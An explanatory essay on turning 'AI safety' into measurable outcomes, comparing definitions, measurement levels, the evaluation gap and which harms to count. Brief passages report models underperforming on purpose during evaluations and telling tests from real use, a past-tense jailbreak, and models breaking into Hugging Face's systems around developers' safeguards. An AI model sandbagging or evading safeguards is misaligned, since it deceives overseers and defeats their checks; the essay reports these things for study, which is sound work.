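# Measuring AI safety by what happens to people: which harms to count and how to track them

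## What it takes to turn "AI safety" into something measurable

AI safety is the usual name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from hurting people, and for the research field, company departments and government bodies built around those efforts. The term has no agreed definition. Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *The increasing impact of AI* gives the definition used by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, which treats AI safety as a branch of machine-learning research that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems reliable. This definition describes what the researchers work on, but it doesn't provide a way to find out whether AI hurt more people this year than last.

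Suppose a company, a regulator and a parent each judge whether the same chatbot is safe. The company says it is, because the chatbot refused almost every request for dangerous instructions in tests before release. The regulator says it isn't, because the company has no working channel for complaints and can't show how the chatbot treats users under eighteen. The parent, whose daughter stopped seeing her friends after she began talking to the chatbot every evening, considers the refusal tests irrelevant. All three have their facts right, but they are using the word "safe" for different measurements.

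Legal texts differ in the same way. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a California bill on powerful AI models. A model could count as safe under the bill but fail the Blueprint's standard, or follow the Blueprint and still cause the critical harm the bill's drafters worried about.

Safety is easier to define in some other industries than in AI. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond that grew out of a January 2023 workshop, gives the example of an aircraft, which is safe if it reaches its destination with its passengers unhurt and without damaging the environment. For AI, the paper lists four competing definitions: the system does no harm, does more good than harm, does less harm than what it replaces, or might one day do less harm than what it replaces.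 A cancer-screening system that misses 8 tumours in 1,000 patients, where doctors used to miss 12, is unsafe by the first definition but safe by the third, which can only be applied if someone knows how many tumours the doctors missed.

### Basic terms

Defining AI safety as a quantity and tracking it through what happens to people requires a few terms. The examples all use the same imaginary chatbot, which answers questions about medicines.

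| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A setback to a person's or group's health, safety, property, rights or other interests | A man takes double the right dose on the chatbot's advice and spends two nights in hospital |
| Hazard | A condition or behaviour that could lead to harm but has not done so yet | The chatbot sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | One hospital stay for every two million dosing questions |
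| Incident | A recorded event in which, by someone's account, an AI system contributed to harm | A newspaper reports the man's case and a database lists it |
| Exposure | Contact with an AI system or its effects, whether a person chose it (personal) or not (ambient) | The man asked the chatbot himself; a patient whose nurse consults it made no such choice |
| Proxy | A quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters, because it is easier to observe | The chatbot's mark on a written pharmacy exam |
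| Construct validity | The degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name | If chatbots with better exam marks also send fewer people to hospital, the mark has some |

Hazard and harm are easy to confuse. A wrong dose displayed on a screen is a hazard, but it doesn't hurt anyone by itself. If a pharmacist catches the error before the patient takes the drug, safety engineers call the event a near miss, meaning that it could have caused serious harm but did not. If nobody catches it and the drug happens to be harmless at that dose, there is no harm and probably no record of the error.

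### Two definitions with the same two blanks

For decades, engineers in transport, defence and manufacturing have practised system safety, which aims to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, *Risk of What*, 2025). Because nobody can prevent every accident, they focus on how likely harm is and how bad it would be (Habli and McDermid, *AI Safety*, 2024). In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) applies the same idea to AI, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

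The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the meeting it hosted at Bletchley Park, describes AI safety as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms may be deliberate or accidental, may affect anyone from one person to the whole world, and include but are not limited to physical, psychological and economic harms. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, still gives this as the government's interpretation.

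Habli's wording is the better starting point for measurement because it describes a condition that a system either meets or fails to meet. The British wording describes an activity, and a government can work hard at prevention and mitigation while total harm rises.

Neither settles which harms count. The British list is open-ended, and the government did not use all of it even at its own summit, which concentrated on misuse and loss of control over advanced systems and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums. Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the word "safety" has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. People in the field disagree about how far it should expand.

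A measurable definition of safety also has to specify how much risk is acceptable. If a chatbot has 100 million users and puts one in a million of them in hospital each year, that is 100 people a year. Whether the chatbot is safe under Habli's definition depends on what counts as "unacceptable", and the British definition sets no threshold. The car industry's phrase, "absence of unreasonable risk", sets a low bar in practice. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) interprets it as not dangerous enough for a recall, and compares it to food being non-toxic, which is a lower standard than being edible.

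The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is newer and more official, but it has the same problem. More than 100 experts guided it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Its glossary defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", but sets no threshold for how unlikely. The definition also leaves out systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market, which the main text treats as a third group alongside misuse and malfunctions.

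### Four levels of measurement

People who say they are measuring AI safety may be measuring any of four things.

Inputs are what an organisation puts into safety, such as staff, spending and written policies, and they are the easiest to count. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, that the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical work on society's resilience to AI, and that the UK AI Security Institute awarded seed grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems. The $25 billion is a pledge, so it does not count as spending until it is paid out.

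Tests of models come next, mostly before release. Developers and outside evaluators give a model standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, or have a "red team" attack it to find weaknesses. Behaviour in use is what the system does once people have it, as seen through logs, user reports and monitoring. Finally, outcome metrics directly measure what happens to people, such as injuries, lost money, lost jobs or recovered health.

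A good result at one level may not carry over to the next, because each level depends on something the previous measure left out. For example, money and staff can go to the wrong problem. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on whether companies' risk-management practices work in the real world, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. A long safety policy is not evidence that a company's product is safer than that of a rival without one, though it may be safer.

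Users ask AI systems things no tester thought of, in other languages, over longer conversations, and for purposes the developer never planned. The outcomes of that use also depend on everyone's other circumstances. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Habli and McDermid recount that the software had misclassified her and her path, but that American accident investigators named the human operator's failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause. With an alert operator, the same software error might have ended as a near miss.

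A model can also fail a test badly without anyone coming to harm, if nobody uses it for the task it fails at or if another safeguard catches the failure.

Readers can mistake behaviour in use for an outcome. OpenAI's own data, which Bengio and colleagues cite, indicate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed. Some were ill before they used it, and the figure would be the same if ChatGPT had made half of them worse or had persuaded half of them to see a doctor. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health problem, but they note that systematic studies are lacking, so the absence of evidence offers little reassurance.

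To tell whether an AI system has increased a harm, it would help to know how many people experienced that harm before its release. The main criticism in SCAI's *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a discussion text from a conference on AI in Singapore, is that technical tests alone cannot measure such an increase or attribute it correctly. The text proposes using data on people and society from before release as a baseline to compare with data from afterwards. Developers seldom have this baseline, and it is late to start collecting it once a product has reached hundreds of millions of people.

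### The gap between tests and the world

Bengio and colleagues call the mismatch between test results and real-world usefulness or risk the "evaluation gap". Part of this gap comes from poor construct validity, meaning that many benchmarks do not measure the ability in their title, since a model can often pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Models in experiments have also performed below their true ability during evaluations, and models increasingly tell tests from real use, so a reassuring score is weaker evidence of safety.

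Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to how a system treats its users. In one study described in the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar to the more reliable versions' scores. This is also a laboratory result, so it shows that one kind of test can miss errors that another finds, but it doesn't show that anyone took the bad advice. Deepfake detection tools allow a more direct comparison between benchmarks and real use. They do about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes (AI-made recordings or images of things that never happened) than on the usual benchmarks.

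It is also impossible to test everything. Researchers got some models to give harmful answers despite their safety training just by putting the request in the past tense. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold before anyone may use it. But Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a general-purpose AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

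The *International AI Safety Report* is even less encouraging about measuring harm directly than about tests, which predict it poorly. In the evidence published up to December 2025, systematic data on prevalence (how many people a harm reaches) and severity remain limited for most of the risks it covers. The main sources on AI-made fake content are incident databases and journalism, which collect cases one at a time. Fraud victims and institutions both keep quiet out of embarrassment. The number of reported cases is rising, but without a denominator (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur), we cannot tell whether the risk is rising too.

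Sexual deepfakes are one of the better-documented harms, but of three figures that Bengio and colleagues collect, only one measures how many people are victims. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, which does not show how many people appear in them. A survey found that 15% of British adults had seen pornographic deepfake images, which measures exposure. The third figure comes from a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% of whom said that someone had made fake or otherwise non-consensual intimate images of them. This is a useful outcome metric, though it misses people who never found out and does not distinguish brief distress from a ruined career.

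### What existing measures cover

Researchers have already proposed many measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) examines what they measure. The team searched the computing literature for papers that proposed a way to check an AI system against any of eleven ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy or dignity. They screened 1,618 papers and kept 257, which yielded 791 separate measures.

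For each measure, they worked out a chain that starts with a component of the system (the data, the model, its output, the user's interaction with the output, or the whole system) and an attribute of that component. A value outside the expected range signals a hazard, which could lead to a harm, by which they mean an adverse experience in somebody's life. In a lending system, for example, the attribute might be how approvals are distributed between two groups of applicants, the hazard an uneven distribution, and the harm a particular family not getting a loan.

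Coverage turned out to be thick at the start of the chain and thin at the end:

- Four principles (fairness, transparency, privacy and trust) account for about 90% of the measures. Dignity, solidarity, sustainability and four others share the rest.
- 57.3% of the measures assess the model and 42.6% its output, against 25.4% for the interaction with users. (A measure can cover more than one component.) Few assess the whole system, and most of those concern energy and other environmental costs.
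- Under harms to society at large, every measure dealt with either the loss of information and understanding or the environment. None addressed cultural, socio-economic or political harm. Nor did any measure address violence that technology makes easier.
- Only 213 of the 791, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for reading the result.

A criterion can be as simple as the "80% rule" for disparate impact. If a bank approves half the applicants from the most favoured group, it should approve at least 40% from any other. Without a criterion, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.7 is acceptable. Although many harms build up slowly, only a few papers, all on environmental impact, discussed how their measures could support long-term monitoring.

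Most importantly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a component to a harm that users went on to experience. One of their examples is the HONEST score, the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words. The score measures a hazard that users might encounter, but we don't know whether a lower score means fewer distressed users, which is again a question of construct validity.

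This finding of zero has limits. The database search covered papers up to August 2023, mostly on systems built for one application, so it missed most research on today's general-purpose chatbots. The review covered papers that propose measures, and someone may have validated one of those measures later in a medical or sociological journal that the search did not reach. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that coding the hazards and harms involved judgement. Still, 791 is a large number of measures to check without finding one, and the *International AI Safety Report*, which uses newer evidence and covers a different subject, describes a similar gap between what evaluators test and what people experience.

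To measure AI safety by what happens to people, someone has to choose which harms count and find metrics for them, both for individuals and for society. They then have to turn scattered reports into rates, and judge whether AI caused a given case and how much AI changes the total. Catastrophes that have never happened need separate treatment because there are no outcomes to count. After these steps, they can weigh the results together and compare them with a standard of "safe".

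## Deciding which harms count

Counting the harms of AI requires first deciding which harms to include. People who write about AI safety hold four main positions: any harm counts, catastrophes come first, only physical and psychological harm counts, or social and systemic harm counts too. Some are concerned with what a research field should study, others with what an engineer should approve or what a government should regulate. None of them set out to design a statistic, so we have to infer which harms each would include in one.

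### Any harm that AI causes

The simplest answer is to count every kind of harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, AI-assisted bioterrorism, privacy, misinformation and lost income. Because the definition mentions development, it also covers harm to people who may never use the product, such as the workers who process its training data.

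Many researchers would accept this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field acts on two narrower ideas. The first, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, limits AI safety wholly or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems. They quote a study that describes members of the AI safety community as interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". The second, the Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, so that work qualifies only if it uses engineers' methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. This would exclude proposals to license the largest training runs and philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, although both aim to reduce harm.

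They argue for the broad definition partly because it explains what the field's projects have in common. A language model writes both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing them, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different fields. They also argue that a field that ranks projects only by how much harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out in advance.

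The practical argument is weaker than it looks. It compares an ideal community, which ranks every project by the harm it can expect to prevent, with communities that face an extra restriction, so the ideal one necessarily wins. Real funders don't know how much harm a project will prevent, and finding out is most of the difficulty. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave "harm" undefined. They write in a footnote that safety work assumes that the outcome in question is harmful and that someone with enough information could tell whether it had happened. The Safety Conception therefore includes job loss if job loss is a harm, but they don't say whether it is.

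Against the usual complaint that this definition covers everything, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it leaves out a good deal of ethical work on AI, including questions about power and legitimacy, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and efforts to make lives better. Suppose a welfare office replaces its caseworkers with an AI system that makes exactly the same decisions, but nobody can question those decisions any more. No claimant gets less money, so on this view the objection to the change is probably about legitimacy, not safety.

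### Catastrophes first

The argument from scale mostly compares expected deaths. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be a million deaths. A fleet of driverless cars that killed 100 people a year would take 10,000 years to kill as many. The one-in-a-thousand figure is hypothetical, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone can defend an actual estimate.

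Another argument is that some harms can't be undone. A psychologist writes in *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, that "catastrophic or existential harms cannot be paid for after the fact." Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers fixed the problems they found. AI can't be made safer this way if the first disaster kills everyone who could have learned from it.

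Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes one of the most extreme versions of this position. *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Following Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, Soares calls an AGI safe if its release has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

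This definition is serious, although it sounds like a joke. Soares thinks that getting the risk from a powerful AGI below 50% would take most of the work, and that anyone who managed it could then lower the risk much further fairly easily. He isn't recommending that anyone accept a 50% risk. He adds that the system has to be powerful enough to matter, because people can already build AI that won't destroy the world. He doesn't much like the word "safety" because it can lead people to treat avoiding harm as the whole goal, and he wants AI to produce very good long-term outcomes.

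The definition is close to useless for measurement. A chatbot that drove 10,000 people to suicide would meet it. Records of outcomes also couldn't show whether a system had met the standard, because a disaster either happens once or doesn't, and that single result can't show whether its chance was 50%. An early reply to Soares's post makes a related complaint, that safety is an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, rather than a single system that doesn't destroy the world.

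People who put catastrophes first are right that outcome data can miss important events. *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, from Homeland Security Newswire, uses one as an opening example: in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, working around safeguards developers had imposed. This would barely show up in a tally of injuries, but someone worried about losing control of AI might consider it one of the most important events of the year.

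Sceptics want to know how such events would lead to disaster. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is named after the slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Its two authors, who have spent much of their careers on environmental predictions of doom, find little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, though they still see reason for concern. They want people to examine how catastrophe could actually come about, and they expect most new risks to resemble old ones. AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* warns that if AI turns out to be like electricity, drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse, for example by increasing inequality.

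Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a milder answer. Under their definition, work on catastrophes loses only its automatic priority, and it will still come first if it prevents the most harm, though they suspect it won't. I don't think this should reassure anyone who fears extinction, because a comparison based on recorded harm will show zero deaths from extinction every year until extinction happens. Anyone who tracks AI safety through outcomes therefore needs a separate register for catastrophes, whichever position they hold.

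### Physical and psychological harm only

Fearnley and colleagues at the University of York start from system safety, the engineering tradition that deals with physical harm, and propose adding psychological harm. Chatbots have far more opportunity to cause it than older machines did. When a user asked one of Google's chatbots a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents, it replied with a string of insults and ended by telling the user to die.

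Psychological harm can also reach people who never talk to the system. Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. Researchers who studied it warned that if Dora took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the difficult ones and might burn out faster.

The team also argues that the law already counts psychological harm from social media. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, for instance, defines harm as "physical or psychological".

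They set a low threshold for psychological harm. Any emotional or mental suffering or distress counts, including passing frustration, because a stricter test, such as a medical diagnosis, would miss much of what users go through. An irritating chatbot isn't necessarily unsafe, since a system is unsafe only if its risk of harm is unacceptable. This threshold works well enough for an engineer judging one product but not for a national count, because a total that includes every moment of frustration could run to hundreds of millions and be uninformative.

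The York team excludes systemic harm, which means damage to institutions, social structures or whole communities beyond injuries to identifiable people. Safety engineers identify a risk, analyse it and evaluate whether it is acceptable. Fearnley and colleagues argue that all three steps fail for systemic harm. Its effects are indirect and slow, and they depend on politics, culture and the economy, so inspecting a model's outputs would not reveal the decline of a democracy, for example.

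I think this argument is right for a team that has to approve one product before release. An engineer can't work out how much one chatbot will weaken trust in elections over the next ten years, and would have to make up an answer if a form required one.

But it's a poor argument about what counts as harm, because it only shows that safety engineers lack the tools. Labour statisticians measure unemployment, and political scientists survey trust in elections. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about the Engineering Conception applies here, since the choice of methods has determined which problems are on the list.

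The argument would also apply to psychological harm, which has most of the same features. Depression develops slowly and has many causes outside the chatbot. In their later paper, Fearnley and Habli mention that the law often leaves psychological harm undefined, which makes it hard to say which risks cause it. Fearnley and colleagues reply that researchers now have better mental health data and better tests for distress. But some systemic harms are easier to count than distress. For example, a regulator can compare how often a bank's system approves loans for two ethnic groups without asking anyone how they feel.

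Some systemic harm is still counted despite this boundary, but only through the victims' distress. Fearnley and colleagues point out that badly designed AI systems have denied care to families, accused people of debts they didn't owe and led to wrongful arrests, and they reasonably assume that the victims suffered psychologically. Suppose a biased hiring tool rejects 1,000 qualified women and 50 of them find out and are upset. Counting only the distress gives 50 victims, and a firm could reduce this number by keeping its rejections more secret.

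The York team assigns social, moral, cultural, political and economic harms to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safety. It does not want anyone to ignore discrimination. In practice, though, if a company moves responsibility for a harm from its safety department to its ethics department and then closes the ethics department, the harm may go unaddressed.

### Social and systemic harm too

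Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published *AI safety on whose terms?* in Science in 2023. They complained that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. They argued that technical safety research alone was inadequate, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers.

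They also argue that people use unchecked digital technologies to gain power and money, that human rights, social justice and democracy suffer as a result, and that work on AI safety has to reduce the risks to these values too. At a workshop that Stanford HAI (2024) describes, Lazar similarly said that setting a goal like "safety" requires both deep technical work and an understanding of incentives and power.

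The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also asked for an expansive definition in 2023. Its report, which Fearnley and colleagues quote, sorts harms by how they arise:

- accidents, such as a self-driving car crash or a hiring algorithm that discriminates
- misuse, such as someone spreading AI-made misinformation
- structural harm from changes in society, politics or the economy
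- upstream harm, such as poor working conditions for people further up the supply chain.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used similar language when she said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to all of humanity to threats to individuals, communities and institutions (quoted in Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*).

Structural harm is real even when nobody can identify a victim. Suppose a city council receives 40,000 AI-written letters about a planning decision and stops reading its post. No resident is injured or loses money, and most won't notice, but everyone in the city has lost a way to be heard. A count of individual injuries would miss this loss.

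A value such as democracy has to be translated into specific harms before anyone can say whether it got worse last year. That is difficult, and people with different politics will do it differently. Lazar and Nelson's position is also broader in one respect than the Safety Conception, which otherwise covers much of the same ground. They would worry about the welfare office whose AI system no one can question even if every payment stayed the same.

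### When the word stretches

The technology journalist Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the term had come to cover nearly every possible downside of automating things with software. Yudkowsky told him that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different problems that need different names. Others feared that if the term included bias and diversity, it would become a target in the culture war, and support for work on bioweapons risks would suffer.

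Albergotti compared AI safety with OSHA, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm. He asked readers to imagine OSHA also having to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. This is a fair argument for having several agencies, but a bad one for counting fewer harms. The United States still treats discrimination at work as a harm, though a separate commission handles it.

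Fearnley and Habli explain the stretching with an idea from psychology. In 2016, Nick Haslam used the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. They can creep vertically, to milder cases, or horizontally, to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word later crept vertically to include one-off and unintentional acts, and horizontally to include acts in offices and on the internet.

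Fearnley and Habli measure how far "safety" has crept from engineers' traditional definition. By that standard, emotional wellbeing is vertical creep, while systemic injustice and extinction are both horizontal creep. Yudkowsky's side, in contrast, treats extinction as the original meaning. Albergotti writes that a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the term for most of the past decade, until others widened it. Nelson told him that the early work had always included a broad range of harms and that the British government had narrowed that range. Each group takes its own usage as the original, so we can't use the term's history to decide which definition is best.

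Fearnley and Habli think the creep encourages people to look at more of what can go wrong and to specify which harms they mean, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" becomes useless in practice. They don't say whether the creep is good or bad overall.

Vertical creep, in which a definition expands to include less severe harms, produces false trends when harm is tracked over time. Suppose a country records 100 AI-related hospital stays in one year. The next year it records 90, but also starts to count reports of distress, of which there are 5,000. The total rises from 100 to 5,090, even though the only harm measured in both years has fallen. A broad definition is workable if it stays the same from year to year.

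### When a risk falls off the list

The failures of a narrow definition can be harder to notice. Future of Being Human's 2026 paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares the risk documents of four leading AI companies. It uses "orphan risks" to mean important risks that no company's own framework covers properly. Maynard, the paper's author, rewrote it from a draft by an AI model.

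The main example is persuasion. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a document on the most serious risks of its models. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI limited the framework to severe harms and removed persuasion, which it decided didn't fit. It defined severe harms as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, OpenAI brought the risk back as "harmful manipulation" in a document written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

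Maynard sees little evidence that persuasion had suddenly become more dangerous in the meantime, but different people now influenced the list. He identifies four filters that determine which risks stay on a list that a company writes for itself: whether the company can measure the risk, how severe the risk is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much dealing with it would put the company at a disadvantage to competitors.

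The evidence comes from published documents, so it shows what companies commit to in public but not everything they do. OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, but outsiders could no longer check this against a published threshold. The York team also cites difficulty of measurement in arguing against including systemic harm. Excluding harms for this reason makes the gap hard to close, because unlisted harms seldom attract the money needed to measure them.

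### Worse than what?

All four positions rely on the idea that harm leaves someone worse off. This can mean worse off than they were before, or worse off than they would have been without the AI system (the counterfactual).

Suppose a worker earns £30,000 when her employer starts using AI to set pay. Her pay rises to £30,600, but without the AI it would have risen to £31,500. She is £600 better off than before and £900 worse off than she would have been. The opposite can happen to a patient with a worsening disease. If an AI system recommends a treatment that slows the decline, he ends the year sicker than he began it but healthier than he would otherwise have been.

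In hiring, the choice of baseline determines whether a biased rejection counts as a harm. A rejected applicant doesn't have the job before or after the screening, so a before-and-after comparison shows no harm, however biased the screening was.

The counterfactual is usually the better test, but it requires deciding what would have taken the AI's place. If human recruiters would have unfairly rejected 30 qualified applicants and the AI unfairly rejects 20, the AI has reduced the harm by 10, but those 20 can still complain that nobody assessed them fairly. The test can also give strange results in single cases. If a criminal who cloned a voice to steal £5,000 would otherwise have stolen it with a fake email, voice cloning left the victim no worse off, even though the thief used it.

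A great advantage of the before-and-after comparison is that both halves are observable. Researchers can never observe the counterfactual, so they face the separate problem of estimating it.

### Consent and benefit

Some people would say that a bad outcome isn't a harm if the person accepted the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, while a pedestrian it hits hasn't agreed to the risk. Respect for people's choices is a good reason to treat the two differently, and a society might accept a higher risk for passengers than for pedestrians.

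I don't think consent is a good reason to leave the passenger out of the count. Hospitals record skiers' broken legs even though the skiers chose to ski. Consent to using AI is also often weaker than consent to skiing. Users seldom know the size of the risk, a 14-year-old can't accept it on the same terms as an adult, and a chatbot that encourages dependence can influence the choice to keep using it. Classifying exposure as personal or ambient already shows who chose the contact, so there is no need to exclude anyone.

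Harms that come with benefits are harder to classify. Nobody counts a surgeon's incision as a harm if the operation saves the patient, because the same person gets both the wound and the cure. But sometimes the benefit goes to someone else. If driverless cars kill three people in a city where human drivers would have killed ten, the change is good, but the three who died may not have been among the ten. It is sensible to publish both the three deaths and the seven lives saved, so that readers can see the harm as well as the improvement, and to weigh benefits against harms only after the counting.

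### Six cases

The four positions lead to different answers for six familiar kinds of case. Their supporters discuss only some of these cases directly, so the other answers are inferred from the reasons they give. Each answer assumes that AI did contribute.

| Case | Any harm | Catastrophes first | Physical and psychological only | Social and systemic too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after chatbot use | Yes: a death | No: far too small in scale | Yes: psychological harm that ends in death | Yes: Nelson's examples include young people's mental health |
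| A voice-clone scam | Yes: stolen money | No: recoverable and small in scale | Partly: the victim's distress, but not the money | Yes: misuse, and Nelson mentions fraud against older people |
| A biased hiring screen | Yes: a lost opportunity | No: a different problem that needs a different name | Partly: only the distress of applicants who find out | Yes: discrimination |
| Job loss | Yes, if losing a job is a harm | No, unless people permanently lose control of the economy | Partly: the distress, but not the wages | Yes: structural change in the economy |
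| A driverless-car death | Yes: a death | No: far too small in scale | Yes: the classic engineering case | Yes: an accident |
| An AI-aided bioweapon | Yes: mass death | Yes, if it could kill enough people | Yes: physical harm | Yes: misuse |

The teenager's case is based on a real one. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died in February 2024 after long daily conversations with a Character.ai chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, which denied her allegations. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Google and Character.ai agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death.

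Engineers count damage to property, but they usually mean equipment and infrastructure rather than stolen money. Fearnley and colleagues put economic harm under ethical AI.

The bioweapon is the only case that all four positions count as a harm, and also the only one that, as far as anyone knows, hasn't happened. A statistic limited to harms everyone accepts would therefore have nothing to count. There is less disagreement than the "no" answers under "catastrophes first" suggest, though. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that a death in a car crash is a harm, but he wants a different name for that problem. If we treat his objection as one about names, everyone agrees on the suicide and the car death too, and the remaining disagreement is about money, fairness and work.

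### Criteria for inclusion

Counting harms under separate headings avoids most of the argument about which ones to call safety problems. The legal scholar writing in Homeland Security Newswire proposes that regulators start from the interests that AI can threaten, and lists safety beside privacy, autonomy and equality. Under that scheme, a biased hiring screen is a harm to equality, and it can be recorded without first deciding whether it is a safety problem.

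The following criteria take the broad list from the Safety Conception and add some of the discipline that its critics ask for.

1. Someone can say who is worse off, and how. "Society" is an acceptable answer only with a specific change, such as a council that no longer reads its letters.
2. The comparison is with what would have happened without the AI, and the people compiling the figures state what they assume would have replaced it. If they can only compare with the past, they label the figure that way.
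3. There is a plausible route from the AI system to the setback. Proof can wait, but two events in the same week aren't enough.
4. Consent and benefits don't remove a case. They go in columns of their own.
5. Each heading has a minimum severity, fixed in advance. For distress, it might be a week off work or a visit to a doctor. If the minimum changes, someone recalculates the earlier years.
6. A harm without a good metric stays on the list, marked "not yet measured".
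7. Possible catastrophes go in a separate register of risks, because a zero in the outcome column says very little about them.

Suppose an AI hiring screen unfairly rejects 1,000 qualified women in a year, and the recruiters it replaced would have rejected 1,200. The entry under unfair treatment is 1,000 people, with a net change of minus 200. Fifty of the women learn what happened, and ten of them are distressed enough to see a doctor. Those ten also appear under psychological harm, but the total number of people harmed stays at 1,000.

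## Measuring harm to individuals

A category such as "psychological harm" can't be measured until someone defines a case and decides how to find cases. Chatbots and mental health are a good example because clinicians have spent decades learning to measure distress and two large AI companies have published figures from their users' conversations, but the clinicians and the companies measure different things.

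### From a harm to a metric

Measuring harm starts with defining it specifically, and "worse mental health" is too vague. Participants in the Stanford workshop behind *AI Safety: Defining and Measuring Potential Harms of Chatbots* (2026) wanted to separate harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and from the user's social and developmental circumstances. A suicide attempt is an outcome. A chatbot agreeing with a desperate user that nothing will improve is a possible mechanism, and the user's age, isolation and history of depression are circumstances. All three are worth recording, but only outcomes should be counted as harm.

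Lists of harms often mix ways of hurting people with conditions people can end up in. *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, for example, lists emotional manipulation alongside addiction. This matters when researchers track the total. If they count every conversation in which a chatbot agrees with a deluded user, a less agreeable model will lower the count even if just as many users end up in hospital.

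It can also hide a harm completely. Many safety tests give a chatbot credit for refusing to continue a conversation about suicide. But Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, 2026) point out that psychotherapy patients whose treatment ends early tend to do worse, and that a dropped call can interrupt a crisis line's work. They don't claim that this proves chatbot refusals are harmful, and counting refusals can't show whether they are.

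The next step is to define a case. If the harm is "suicidal thoughts that grow more serious while someone is using a chatbot", a case could be an adult who discussed personal problems with a chatbot in at least four of the past twelve weeks, and whose suicidal thoughts were more serious at the end of the twelve weeks than at the start. This definition specifies who counts, how much contact they need and over what period, but deliberately leaves open whether the chatbot caused the change.

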